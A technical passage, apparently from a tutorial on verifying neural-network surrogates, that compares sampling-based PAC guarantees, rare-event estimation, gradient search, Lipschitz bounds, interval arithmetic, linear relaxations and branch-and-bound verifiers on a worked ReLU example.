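The bound on N above comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, and "approximately" to the permitted disagreement rate ε. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to trees extracted from a network. Its algorithm, TREPAC, draws a sample, labels it with the network, and grows a tree until the tree disagrees with at most k of those labels or reaches a size limit.

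With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every tree in the allowed class that disagrees with the network on at most k sampled inputs disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution. The sample can come from any distribution, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to inputs from a different one.

Ozaki and colleagues tested this on four language models of the BERT family, which fill in a missing word. The trees predicted whether a model would fill in "he" or "she" in sentences of the form "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the number of samples required ranged from 124 for trees with three internal nodes and no errors to 546 for trees with 18 internal nodes and up to 15 errors. The most frequent rule in the extracted trees predicted "she" for nurses.

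A guarantee of at least 80% agreement is weak, and here the exact figure could have been computed. The template has 5 birth periods, 9 locations and 8 occupations, so it produces only 360 sentences. Six of the sixteen sample sizes are larger than that. Running a model once on every sentence would have given the exact rate at which any tree disagreed with it, with no ε or δ.

The theorem is also wrong at k = 0, where it gives a sample size smaller than the classical formula's by ln(1/ε)/ε. The proof uses ε as an upper bound on ε^j for every j from 0 to k, but ε^0 is 1. For the 10^15 formulas, the theorem would give about 30,600 samples instead of 37,500. With 30,600 samples, the bound on the failure probability is 50, which guarantees nothing. At ε = 0.2, the difference is only about eight samples. A direct binomial calculation, using the number of trees that the paper assumes, suggests that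 the paper's own sample sizes were large enough.

### Fitting a formula together with its margin

Counting formulas doesn't work well when a surrogate has real-valued coefficients. Scenario optimisation, a technique from control engineering, avoids the count for some kinds of surrogate. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses it in the tool DeepPAC, which describes a network near one input by an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) and an error margin λ.

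DeepPAC draws K random inputs from a small box around the chosen input and runs the network on them. It then looks for the coefficients that make λ as small as possible while keeping the affine function within λ of the network at every sample. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. If the programme has v unknowns, including λ, and

K ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/η) + v),

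then with confidence at least 1 − η the fitted function is within λ of the network except on a set of inputs with probability at most ε. Here η plays the part of δ. Li and colleagues use the uniform distribution on the box, so the guarantee concerns the fraction of the box's volume where the margin fails.

Like the bound for a set H, this one lets the tester use the same samples for the fit and the guarantee, but it doesn't require a finite set of candidates. At ε = 0.001, each fitted coefficient adds 2,000 samples, compared with 22,000 for a 32-bit constant in the count above. The theorem requires a convex problem, roughly one with no separate local optima. Fitting a polynomial with a fixed list of terms qualifies because the polynomial's value is linear in the coefficients, but searching over the shapes of expressions does not qualify.

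Li and colleagues work through a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two output classes. They fit the difference between the two class scores, which is negative wherever the network picks the first class. There are four unknowns, so ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001 require 2,182 samples. The fit is

−22.4051 + 2.800x₁ − 9.095x₂, with λ = 9.821.

The affine function is largest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where it equals about −10.51. Adding the margin gives −0.69, still negative, so with 99.9% confidence, the network picks the first class on at least 99% of the square. The margin is nearly as large as the affine function's distance from zero at that corner, so this surrogate is good enough to show which class the network picks but describes the scores poorly.

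For networks that read handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the full programme has 7,065 coefficients and more than 630,000 constraints even at ε = 0.4. It ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes. DeepPAC therefore fits the coefficients with methods that need fewer computing resources but don't support the overall guarantee. It then holds the coefficients fixed and draws a fresh sample to fit only λ. Because λ is the only unknown, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001 require 1,582 samples, however many inputs the network has. This step works for any fixed surrogate, including one from symbolic regression.

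### A billion random inputs

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) defines a measure of how closely one network copies another. Two functions f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for a random x in S. Here ε is the tolerance on the output, and δ is the highest allowed probability that the outputs differ by more than ε. The measure applies equally well when g is a formula.

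They set δ = 10^−9, drew a billion random inputs with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and reported the largest difference between the outputs. This took less than an hour per network. For a network with 80 inputs and 4,020 weights, the largest difference was 2^−45.5.

By the 3/N rule, a billion samples with no disagreements support an upper bound of 3 × 10^−9 on the disagreement rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 10^−9, a billion samples would contain no disagreements about 37% of the time. The published figures are therefore best read as measurements. Claiming a rate of at most 10^−9 with the same confidence would require three billion samples with no disagreements.

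Carlini and colleagues also proved bounds on the worst-case error for the same pairs of networks. For the 80-input network, the proven bound was 2^−40.4, about 34 times the largest sampled difference. Across the six copies they made, the ratio ranged from under 3 to about 300. The gap may come partly from larger differences at unsampled inputs and partly from slack in the proofs, but we can't determine how much comes from each using these two numbers alone.

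### Disagreements too rare to sample

Estimating a small probability takes even more samples than putting an upper bound on it. With N samples and a true probability p, the relative error of a plain sampling estimate is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires Np = 100. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives this requirement for engineering failures as 10^(r+2) samples for a probability of 10^−r, which is 10^11 samples for a probability of one in a billion.

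Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing more often from where disagreements occur and then correcting for the oversampling. In the spiked example, a tester could draw half of the samples from a window of width 0.01 around the spike and the other half from the rest of the interval. Samples in the window are then 50 times as likely as under the uniform distribution, so each disagreement there counts as 1/50. About one sample in twenty hits the spike instead of one in a thousand, and the estimate is still correct on average.

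It is hard to know where to put the window. A second spike elsewhere would receive only about half as many samples as before. Adaptive methods can make this worse because they move the window towards the failures they have already found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a two-dimensional test case with three failure regions, where such methods can easily overlook the third region and then report a biased probability.

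In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a small transformer gives a particular next token the highest score on random inputs from a specified distribution. The transformers had one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model 2^32 times, or about 4.3 billion, to establish the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method had only 2^16 runs, or 65,536. With that few runs, plain sampling almost always returns an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

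Importance sampling gave the best results, but it has to find actual inputs that trigger the rare token, so it fails when those are hard to find. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need an example. One records the network's internal activity just before the output and splits each recording into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the token. This turns 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

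Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the independence assumption tends to produce overestimates, and that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. They adapt a different method, adaptive multilevel splitting, which writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For example, an event with probability 10^−9 can be split into nine successive steps, each with probability 1/10. The method starts with a population of random points and scores each one by how close it is to the event. It sets a threshold, discards the points below it and replaces them with copies of the survivors. It then moves the copies at random without letting them drop below the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions of points that survive each round.

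In its ideal form, this estimate is unbiased. Parulekar and Liu apply it to internal activity rather than text and must first fit a distribution to that activity, so their version is unbiased only as far as the fitted distribution is right. It often beat the strongest earlier method when they penalised over- and underestimates about equally, but methods that overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Someone checking a surrogate would probably prefer to penalise underestimates heavily, because an underestimate makes the match look better than it is.

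Splitting applied to a surrogate would naturally use the absolute discrepancy as its score and the tolerance as its final threshold. This works if inputs with large discrepancies have neighbours with fairly large ones. It would probably fail with the spike at x = 0.5, because the surviving points would gather around 0.25 and 0.75, where the smooth part of the discrepancy peaks, and leave the region around the spike.

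Other recent work doesn't yet apply directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a method for estimating how often a language model produces harmful outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates a network's average output without sampling, but demonstrates this only for wide, untrained networks with random weights.

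### Searching for the worst input

Random sampling is a poor way to find a counterexample if the functions disagree only in a few small regions. Gradient ascent searches for one by starting at some input, computing how the absolute discrepancy changes with each coordinate, and taking a small step in the direction of steepest increase. If the step leaves the declared domain, the search moves back to the edge. It repeats this for a number of steps, then restarts from a different input.

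In the running example, the slope of the discrepancy on the left half is 0.5 − 2x. At the starting point x = 0.1, the discrepancy is 0.04 and the slope is 0.3. A step of 0.25 times the slope leads to x = 0.175, where the discrepancy is 0.057. This already refutes the claim that the discrepancy stays within a tolerance of 0.05. Each further step halves the distance to the peak at x = 0.25.

Ascent from 0.1 would take the same path if the network also had the spike. The spike changes the slope only within its width of 0.001, so a search that starts outside it ends at 0.25 or 0.75 and returns 0.0625. A successful search refutes the claim, but a failed one proves nothing about the worst-case error, however many restarts it had.

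A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf and jumps at the boundaries, so its slope doesn't show where the jumps are. It is better to search each leaf's region separately. If the surrogate is a formula, reading it can suggest which inputs to check. In the previous section's surrogate for multiplication, these are the integers where the fraction's denominator is nearly zero, such as 132.

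Li and colleagues compared sampling with search on image classifiers by measuring how much every pixel of an image could change, on a scale of 255 brightness levels, before the network's decision changed. PROVERO, a tool that tests only the decisions at random inputs, certified disagreement rates below 1% with 99.9% confidence, in most cases for changes of more than 100 levels. A standard gradient attack with 40 steps found counterexamples at smaller changes. Both results can hold because wrong decisions can be very rare among random images and still be easy to find by following the gradient.

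DeepPAC's estimates were mostly lower than the smallest change at which the attack succeeded and higher than what a formal verifier could prove. This is probably because DeepPAC evaluates its affine function at the worst corner of the box, which random samples rarely come near when there are hundreds of inputs. The corner is also a useful place to start a search, since running the network there shows whether the decision really changes. Neither the attack nor DeepPAC rules out a counterexample at a smaller change.

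### From a grid of samples to a bound

A Lipschitz constant turns samples into a statement about every input. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the discrepancy, so that the discrepancy changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. In one dimension, suppose someone evaluates both functions at evenly spaced points a distance h apart, including both ends of the interval, and the largest absolute discrepancy at these points is M. Every other input is within h/2 of a tested one. The worst-case error is therefore at most

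M + L·h/2.

This bound is sound and involves no probability. The tested inputs don't have to be random, and can be the same ones used in the search for the formula, because the argument also covers the inputs between them.

In the running example, the tests at 0, 0.5 and 1 give M = 0 and h = 0.5. The true Lipschitz constant of the discrepancy is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, twice the actual worst-case error of 0.0625. Someone who knows only the constants of the two functions, 1.5 for the network and 2 for the parabola, can use their sum, L = 3.5, because the discrepancy can't change faster than that. The resulting bound of 0.875 is much looser because adding the constants ignores how the two functions rise together.

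A finer grid can make up for a poor constant L. To prove that the discrepancy stays within 0.07, L·h/2 must be at most 0.0075, the gap between 0.0625 and 0.07. That takes 35 evenly spaced points with L = 0.5 and 235 with L = 3.5. No grid can prove a tolerance of exactly 0.0625 this way, because L·h/2 is never zero. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

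The method also gives a valid bound for the spike. The spike's sides have a slope of 2,000, so L is about 2,000 and the three tests give a bound of about 500. This is too loose to be useful, which shows that three tests are far too few.

### Where the constant comes from

The check is safe only if L is an upper bound on the true constant. One such bound is the product of the layers' constants. For a ReLU layer, the largest singular value of the weight matrix can serve as the constant, because it is the most the matrix can stretch a distance, and applying ReLU afterwards never increases a distance (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025, *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*). In the running example, the two layers have largest singular values √2 and √1.25, so the bound is 1.58, slightly more than the true 1.5. In deeper networks the product can be much too large, because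 multiplying the constants assumes that every layer stretches most in the same direction as the previous layer did.

Another common approach is to estimate the constant as the largest slope between sampled inputs, which can only underestimate it. In the running example, the discrepancy is zero at all three test inputs, so the estimated slope and the resulting "bound" are both zero.

| What the tester uses | Bound from the tests at 0, 0.5 and 1 |
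| --- | --- |
| Slope of the discrepancy estimated from the tests (0) | 0, which is false |
| Second derivative of the discrepancy (−2 on each half) | 0.0625 |
| True constant of the discrepancy (0.5) | 0.125 |
| Sum of the true constants (1.5 + 2) | 0.875 |
| Layer product for the network plus 2 for the formula | 0.895 |

The second-derivative bound is exact here, but it requires knowing that the network's only kink is at 0.5, one of the tested points.

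A large network's exact Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope, is hard to compute because it depends on which units are on together, and n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many famous problems that have no known ones. A small construction shows this for networks with one hidden layer under Euclidean distance.

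Any graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them, can be turned into a network with one hidden ReLU unit for each point and one input for each line. Each line's input connects to the units at the line's two ends, with weight +1 to one and −1 to the other, and the network's output is the sum of all the units. The output's slope with respect to a line's input is +1 or −1 if exactly one of those two units is on, and 0 otherwise. Each unit also has its own extra input with a very small weight, so that any combination of units can be on.

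The squared length of the gradient is then the number of lines with exactly one end on, plus a remainder that stays below 1 if the extra weights are small enough. The steepest slope therefore gives the largest number of lines that a division of the points into two groups can cut. Finding that number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. Carlini and colleagues note that the worst-case error, the largest difference between two networks, is also NP-hard even to approximate.

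Ataei and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to bound a different error, the one between a trained network and the unknown function that produced its training data. If both functions have Lipschitz constant L and the network fits its training data, their simplest bound at a new input is 2L times the distance to the nearest training input, plus the largest possible noise in the data. They call such bounds distance-aware because the bounds grow with distance from the training data.

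Their main result is a tighter bound for a particular architecture, in which small ReLU networks process each input separately and splines (piecewise polynomials) combine the results. The bound is the spline part's error plus the product of the ReLU part's error and the spline part's Lipschitz constant. It holds only if L is an upper bound for the true function, but they estimate L from the training data, so their experiments can show that the bounds usually hold, but not that they always do. With DAREK, an earlier method of the same kind, the true value fell outside the supposed worst-case bound at up to 8.2% of test inputs.

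When we check a surrogate, the network takes the place of the unknown function. We can query it anywhere without noise and compute an upper bound on its constant from its weights. We can therefore check, for a network, the assumption that Ataei and colleagues have to make about the world.

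## Bounding the difference over a region with interval arithmetic and linear bounds

A Lipschitz constant reduces what we know about the discrepancy to one number. We can often get a tighter bound by working through the operations of the network and the formula one at a time, using ranges of values instead of single numbers. This requires the network's weights, not only its outputs.

### Arithmetic with ranges

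Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an interval that contains it. An operation on intervals returns an interval that contains every result the operation could give. Daumas, Lester and Muñoz (2007), in *Verified Real Number Calculations*, list rules for the usual operations. For u between a and b, and v between c and d, the main rules (with ReLU added) are:

| Operation | Resulting interval |
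| --- | --- |
| u + v | [a + c, b + d] |
| u − v | [a − d, b − c] |
| u · v | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
| 1/v | [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain 0 |
| ReLU(u) | [max(0, a), max(0, b)] |
| exp(u) | [exp(a), exp(b)] |

ReLU and the exponential never decrease, so their extreme values are at the ends of the interval. A product uv is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so its extremes are at the corners of the box formed by the two factors' intervals. For a sine on [a, b], we start with the range between sin(a) and sin(b), then raise the upper end to 1 if the interval contains a peak and lower the lower end to −1 if it contains a trough. Squares have a separate rule because the product rule ignores that u² is never negative. For u in [−1, 1], the product rule gives u·u the range [−1, 1], while the square rule gives [0, 1].

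A short proof shows that the final interval contains the true output. The starting interval contains any given input x from the declared domain. Each operation's rule covers every combination of values in its input intervals, so if those intervals contain the true values, the resulting interval contains the true result. Applying this to each operation in turn shows that the last interval contains the true output at x. Since x was arbitrary, the same holds for every input in the domain. Daumas and colleagues checked this argument, including the rules for elementary functions, in a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof.

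In the running example, x is in [0, 1]. The first unit's output is in [0, 1], and half of it is in [0, 0.5]. The second unit receives x − 0.5, which is in [−0.5, 0.5], and outputs a value in [0, 0.5]. The network's output is therefore in [0, 1]. The formula x² is also in [0, 1], so by the subtraction rule, the discrepancy is in [−1, 1].

This is the same loose bound of 1 as in the first section. The true range of the discrepancy is [0, 1/16].

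### The dependency problem

The ranges for f and g in this calculation are both exact, so all of the slack comes from the subtraction. For the discrepancy to be −1, the network would have to output 0 while the formula outputs 1, which would require x to be 0 and 1 at the same time. The subtraction rule allows for this because it uses only the two intervals and not the fact that both came from the same x. Even subtracting the network from itself would give [−1, 1] instead of 0.

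This is called the dependency problem, and it can occur whenever a variable appears more than once in an expression. The result therefore depends on how we write the function. In an example from Daumas and colleagues, x − x² on [0, 1] gives [−1, 1], x(1 − x) gives [0, 1], and 1/4 − (1/2 − x)² gives the exact range, [0, 1/4]. The last form is exact because x appears only once. The completed squares for the running example are exact for the same reason. On the left half of the interval, 1/16 − (x − 0.25)² gives [0, 1/16].

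We had to know the network's linear pieces to complete the square, and there is no fast general method for finding the best form. *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) notes that computing the tightest enclosure is NP-hard even for polynomials in several variables.

A simpler remedy is to split the domain into cells and bound the discrepancy on each one. The bounds still treat the network's x and the formula's x as independent, but within a narrow cell the two can't differ much. Both functions increase on [0, 1], so on a cell from p to q the discrepancy is between f(p) − q² and f(q) − p². With 40 equal cells, the highest upper bound is 0.6625 − 0.5625 = 0.1, on the cell from 0.75 to 0.775, and the lowest lower bound is −0.0375, on the last cell. This proves that the network and the formula differ by at most 0.1 on [0, 1].

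Further splitting tightens the bound slowly. If the number of cells N is a multiple of four, the bound is 1/16 + 1.5/N, so proving a tolerance of 0.07 takes 200 cells.

The mean value form, one of the alternatives described in *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (Xu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), improves much faster. It takes the function's value at the midpoint m of a cell and adds the product of two intervals, one for the function's slope over the cell and one for x − m. On the cell from 0.2 to 0.3, the discrepancy at the midpoint is 0.0625 and its slope, 0.5 − 2x, is in [−0.1, 0.1]. The distance from the midpoint is at most 0.05, so the discrepancy is between 0.0575 and 0.0675. Ten cells are now enough to prove a tolerance of 0.07. The bound is tighter because this method subtracts the slopes of the two functions before multiplying by the width of the cell.

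Daumas and colleagues used the same idea to compare the arctangent with a three-term polynomial approximation for inputs between −1/30 and 1/30. Here the arctangent plays the role of the network and the polynomial that of the surrogate. If we bound the two functions separately, the enclosure of their difference is about twice as wide as the cell, so a tolerance of 2⁻¹⁴ requires at least about 1,100 cells. The mean value form needs only one cell for the whole interval, because the slopes of the two functions are nearly equal.

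### Keeping poles out of formulas

The rule for interval division requires that the denominator's interval exclude zero, and a symbolic regression program can use this condition to screen candidate formulas. It can compute an interval for every denominator in a formula over the declared domain and reject the formula if any interval contains zero. It can check in the same way that logarithms receive only positive numbers. A formula that passes has no poles anywhere in the domain, including between the recorded inputs.

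The surrogate for three-digit multiplication from an earlier section contains the fraction 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀)). For x₀ from 100 to 999, the sine covers [−1, 1], so the denominator's interval is [−29.64, 32.96]. Because this interval contains zero, the check would have rejected the formula. The rejection is correct, since the denominator does cross zero many times in that range.

The check can also reject harmless formulas. The denominator x² − x + 1 is never below 3/4, but on [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives it the range [0, 2], which includes zero. Splitting the domain at 0.5 gives the ranges [0.5, 1.25] and [0.25, 1.5]. Both exclude zero, so the check accepts the formula. There may not be time for much splitting in a search that tests many thousands of candidates, so the search will probably reject some good formulas.

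### Lines instead of constants

An interval encloses a function between two constants, while a linear relaxation encloses it between two linear functions of the input and so preserves much of the information about how the function changes with the input.

Suppose a ReLU unit receives a value z between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Over this interval, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) bounds the ReLU from above, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 bounds it from below. If z can't change sign, the unit is already linear and needs no relaxation. For a convex function such as x² or an exponential, the chord between the ends of the interval is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound.

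In the running example, the first unit is simply x on [0, 1]. The second unit's input is between −0.5 and 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5x. With α = 0.5, its lower line is 0.5x − 0.25. Adding half of the first unit gives

x − 0.25 ≤ f(x) ≤ x.

For the formula, the chord from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the tangent at 0.5 give

x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x.

When we subtract the second pair of bounds from the first, the terms in x cancel, and the discrepancy is in [−0.25, 0.25]. One pass over the whole domain therefore gives an interval a quarter as wide as the one from plain interval arithmetic.

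We have to subtract the lines before computing a numerical range. Computing a range for each function first would give [−0.25, 1] for both and [−1.25, 1.25] for the discrepancy, which is wider than the range from plain intervals.

A single split at 0.5 makes the bound exact. On the left half, the second unit is off and the network is exactly 0.5x. The chord of x² there is also 0.5x, and the tangent at 0.25 is 0.5x − 1/16, so the discrepancy is in [0, 1/16]. On the right half, the network and the chord are both 1.5x − 0.5, and the tangent at 0.75 is 1/16 lower, so the discrepancy is again in [0, 1/16]. This is the same result we got by completing the two squares.

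| Method | Cells | Range for the discrepancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| Interval arithmetic | 40 | [−0.0375, 0.1] |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | [−0.25, 0.25] |
| Linear relaxation | 2 | [0, 0.0625] |

The second half of this success depends on the example, because we split exactly at the network's only kink. In a larger network, a few splits will not make every unit linear.

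### Zonotopes

To carry such linear information through many layers, a program can write every value in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared noise variables, each between −1 and 1. A list of values in this form describes a zonotope, the shape that results from applying a linear map to a box and shifting it. Teuber and colleagues use zonotopes to compare networks with each other.

Weighted sums are exact in this representation because we only add the coefficients. For each unstable ReLU, one whose input can have either sign, we add a new noise variable to cover the gap between its two parallel bounding lines. To turn an expression into an interval, we sum the absolute values of its coefficients and go that far on either side of the centre.

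For the running example, let x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁. The second unit's input is 0.5ε₁, and its output becomes 0.125 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.125ε₂, where ε₂ is new. The network's output is then

f = 0.375 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.125ε₂.

Squaring x gives 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₁². The last term is between 0 and 0.25, so we can replace it with 0.125 + 0.125ε₃:

g = 0.375 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.125ε₃.

The centres and the ε₁ terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving 0.125ε₂ − 0.125ε₃, which is in [−0.25, 0.25] as before. The remaining slack is a smaller version of the dependency problem, because the zonotope treats ε₂ and ε₃ as independent although both depend on x.

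Dependencies also build up inside a network, because units in one layer take inputs from the same units in the layer before. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured the effect on six networks with between 3 and 6 layers. For input intervals of width 0.02, plain interval arithmetic gave output intervals with an average width of about 210. Tracking each unit as a linear function of the inputs, with a new variable for each unstable ReLU, reduced the average to 0.41. The largest network, where the width fell from 1,089 to 1.2, dominates these averages, but the width also fell from 4.7 to 0.62 on the smallest. On the largest network, the running time on an ordinary processor rose only from 0.058 to 0.092 seconds.

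### Working backwards from the difference

Zonotope methods work forwards from the inputs, while CROWN works backwards from the quantity we want to bound. Here that quantity is the discrepancy, so we first build a single computation graph, a diagram of all the operations in f and g. The input x feeds both the network and the formula, and the last node subtracts one output from the other.

If r₁ and r₂ are the outputs of the two hidden units and s is the square, the discrepancy is

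0.5r₁ + r₂ − s.

To find an upper bound, we replace each term with a line that cannot make the total smaller. The coefficient of r₂ is positive, so we use its upper line, 0.5x. The coefficient of s is negative, so we use its lower line, x − 0.25. The first unit is exactly x. The total is 0.5x + 0.5x − x + 0.25 = 0.25. The x terms cancel because the backward pass adds up the contributions from every path to the input, including the one through the formula.

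For a lower bound, we choose the opposite lines. The lower line for the ReLU has a free slope α. With α = 0 or α = 1, the lower bound on the discrepancy is −0.5, but with α = 0.5 it is −0.25. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes such slopes to tighten the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the bound holds even if the tuning is poor, though it may be looser.

To draw the lines for a unit, the program needs limits on that unit's input. In a deeper network, it gets them by treating that input as the final output and running a separate backward pass. Looser limits produce looser lines, and this looseness tends to accumulate over the layers.

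The cancellation in the running example is unusually complete because the network and the formula have the same average slope on [0, 1]. A deep network's relaxation may be too loose for the formula's linear bounds to cancel much of it. Teuber and colleagues cite early work that found the same difficulty when verifiers bounded two networks independently. This led to methods that propagate the difference between similar networks layer by layer, but a formula has no layers to match the network's.

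### Branch and bound

We split the running example at 0.5 by hand. Branch and bound automates this. It keeps a list of regions, starting with the whole domain, and takes one at a time. If the bound for a region is within the tolerance, the region is finished. Otherwise, the program can evaluate the discrepancy at a point in the region, and if that exceeds the tolerance, the point is a counterexample. If it finds no counterexample, it splits the region and adds the parts to the list. The claim is proved when the list is empty.

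With a tolerance of 0.07, the program computes three bounds for the running example. The first, 0.25, is too loose to pass, and the discrepancy at the midpoint is 0, so the program splits the interval at 0.5. Both halves then have a bound of 0.0625 and pass. With a tolerance of 0.05, both halves fail, and the program finds a counterexample at x = 0.25, the midpoint of the left half.

This procedure can't overlook the narrow spike that sampling and gradient ascent could miss. Plain interval arithmetic on [0, 1] gives the spike's three ReLU units a combined range of [−2000, 2000], which is too loose to be useful but includes the spike. Splitting the interval wherever a unit switches on gives pieces on which the network is linear, and the tip of the spike is an endpoint of one of them. Because of the spike, no sound method could prove a tolerance of 0.07 for that network.

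Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verification methods for ReLU networks were special cases of branch and bound. A verifier can split on whether a unit is on or off, rather than splitting the input domain, and the unit is linear in each case. With one input, this means splitting an interval at the unit's kink. With several inputs, the boundary between "on" and "off" is usually at an angle to the axes, so splitting the domain into axis-aligned boxes never exactly separates the two.

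*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives the example of a small network with two hidden units that computes the larger of x and y for inputs between 0 and 1. Its output ranges over [0, 1], but plain intervals give [0, 2] and linear bounds give [0, 1.5]. Cutting the input square once along the diagonal x = y is enough to prove that the output is at most 1. Repeated cuts parallel to the axes bring the upper bound closer to 1 but never prove this, because some box always contains part of the diagonal.

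The tool DCut makes slanted cuts. It was tested on a standard set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. In 93.5% of cases, it needed fewer subproblems than an older tool that cuts along the axes. In one case, it verified 64 subproblems and the older tool verified 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because it has to solve linear programmes to place each cut, so anyone choosing a verifier should compare running times as well as the number of splits.

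### Sines, products and exponentials

Branch and bound for ReLU networks isn't enough for most surrogates. A formula from symbolic regression, for example, may contain sines, products and exponentials, which don't become linear after a finite number of splits. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to such functions. Its framework, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the annual contest for network verifiers in 2023 and 2024. GenBaB accepts any computation graph built from supported operations, so one graph can contain the network, the formula and the subtraction.

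Each operation needs its own linear bounds. For a product uv with u between a and b and v between c and d, the bounds come from multiplying quantities that can't be negative. Since (u − a)(v − c) ≥ 0, we have

uv ≥ cu + av − ac.

Using (b − u)(d − v) ≥ 0 instead gives another lower bound, du + bv − bd. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid, so GenBaB can tune the weights in the same way as the slope α. There are two similar upper bounds. For a sine, GenBaB uses the chord if the curve stays on one side of it over the interval, and otherwise a tangent with an adjustable point of contact.

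GenBaB splits the range of a value inside the graph, such as the input to a sine. A sine has no single sensible split point, as a ReLU does at zero, and the middle of the range can be a poor choice. Before verification starts, GenBaB therefore tries many possible ranges and split points for each type of function and records which split leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. This took 112 seconds for a sine network, and the resulting table can be reused for every claim about that network.

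The program also has to choose which value to split. Computing a full new bound for every candidate would be too slow, so GenBaB estimates the improvement from linear bounds it saved during the first pass.

Most of the tests check whether an image classifier keeps its decision when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. For each network, Shi and colleagues removed the images that a simple version of CROWN could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. They allowed 300 seconds for each remaining image. The feed-forward networks in the results below have four layers, with the stated number of units in each hidden layer. GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

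| Network | Open cases | Proved without branching | Proved with GenBaB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sine, 100 units | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 500 units | 100 | 4 | 22 |
| Sigmoid, 100 units | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| GELU, 100 units | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| One-layer vision transformer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 72 |
| Power-grid network with formulas | 22 | 16 | 22 |

For the smaller sine network, choosing which value to split mattered much more than choosing where to split it. An adaptation of an older splitting rule that always split in the middle proved 9 cases. The new rule for choosing what to split raised this to 56, and the recorded split points added 4 more.

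The power-grid benchmark is the closest to checking a surrogate. A network takes electricity demand as input and outputs an operating plan for the power plants. Formulas with sines, products and squares then calculate whether the plan breaks physical limits. GenBaB bounds the network and the formulas as one graph. It proved 22 of the 23 cases, and an attack found a counterexample in the other.

None of these tests bounds the difference between a network and a formula that describes it, and most cover only a tiny box around a single image, whereas a surrogate's declared domain is usually much larger. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* by Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) reports that bounding methods have handled networks with up to a million units or more than 100 layers, but it distinguishes such local claims, about the neighbourhood of one input,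 from global ones. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier can bound the discrepancy over a whole domain.

### When a bound fails

A bound of 0.25 is inconclusive for a tolerance of 0.07, because the relaxation includes combinations of values that no input produces.

Many cases in the table above are undecided. For the larger sine network, GenBaB proved 22 of the 100 open cases within the time limit, and the attack had found no counterexample to any of the other 78. Some of the 78 may have counterexamples that are hard to find, and others may be true but need more time or tighter linear bounds to prove.

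Interval arithmetic can sometimes show that every point in a region is a counterexample. On the cell from 0.24 to 0.26, the network's output is in [0.12, 0.13] and the formula's is in [0.0576, 0.0676], so the discrepancy is in [0.0524, 0.0724]. The lower end is above 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.05 fails throughout the cell. An interval that extends to both sides of the tolerance is inconclusive.

Splitting can also go on forever. If the tolerance is exactly 1/16, the claim is true, but plain interval arithmetic never proves it, because its bound of 1/16 + 1.5/N is too high for every N. Daumas and colleagues point out the same limitation in their method when two quantities are equal, because ever closer approximations never determine whether they differ. Linear relaxation avoids the problem in the running example, but only because the bound becomes exact after one split.

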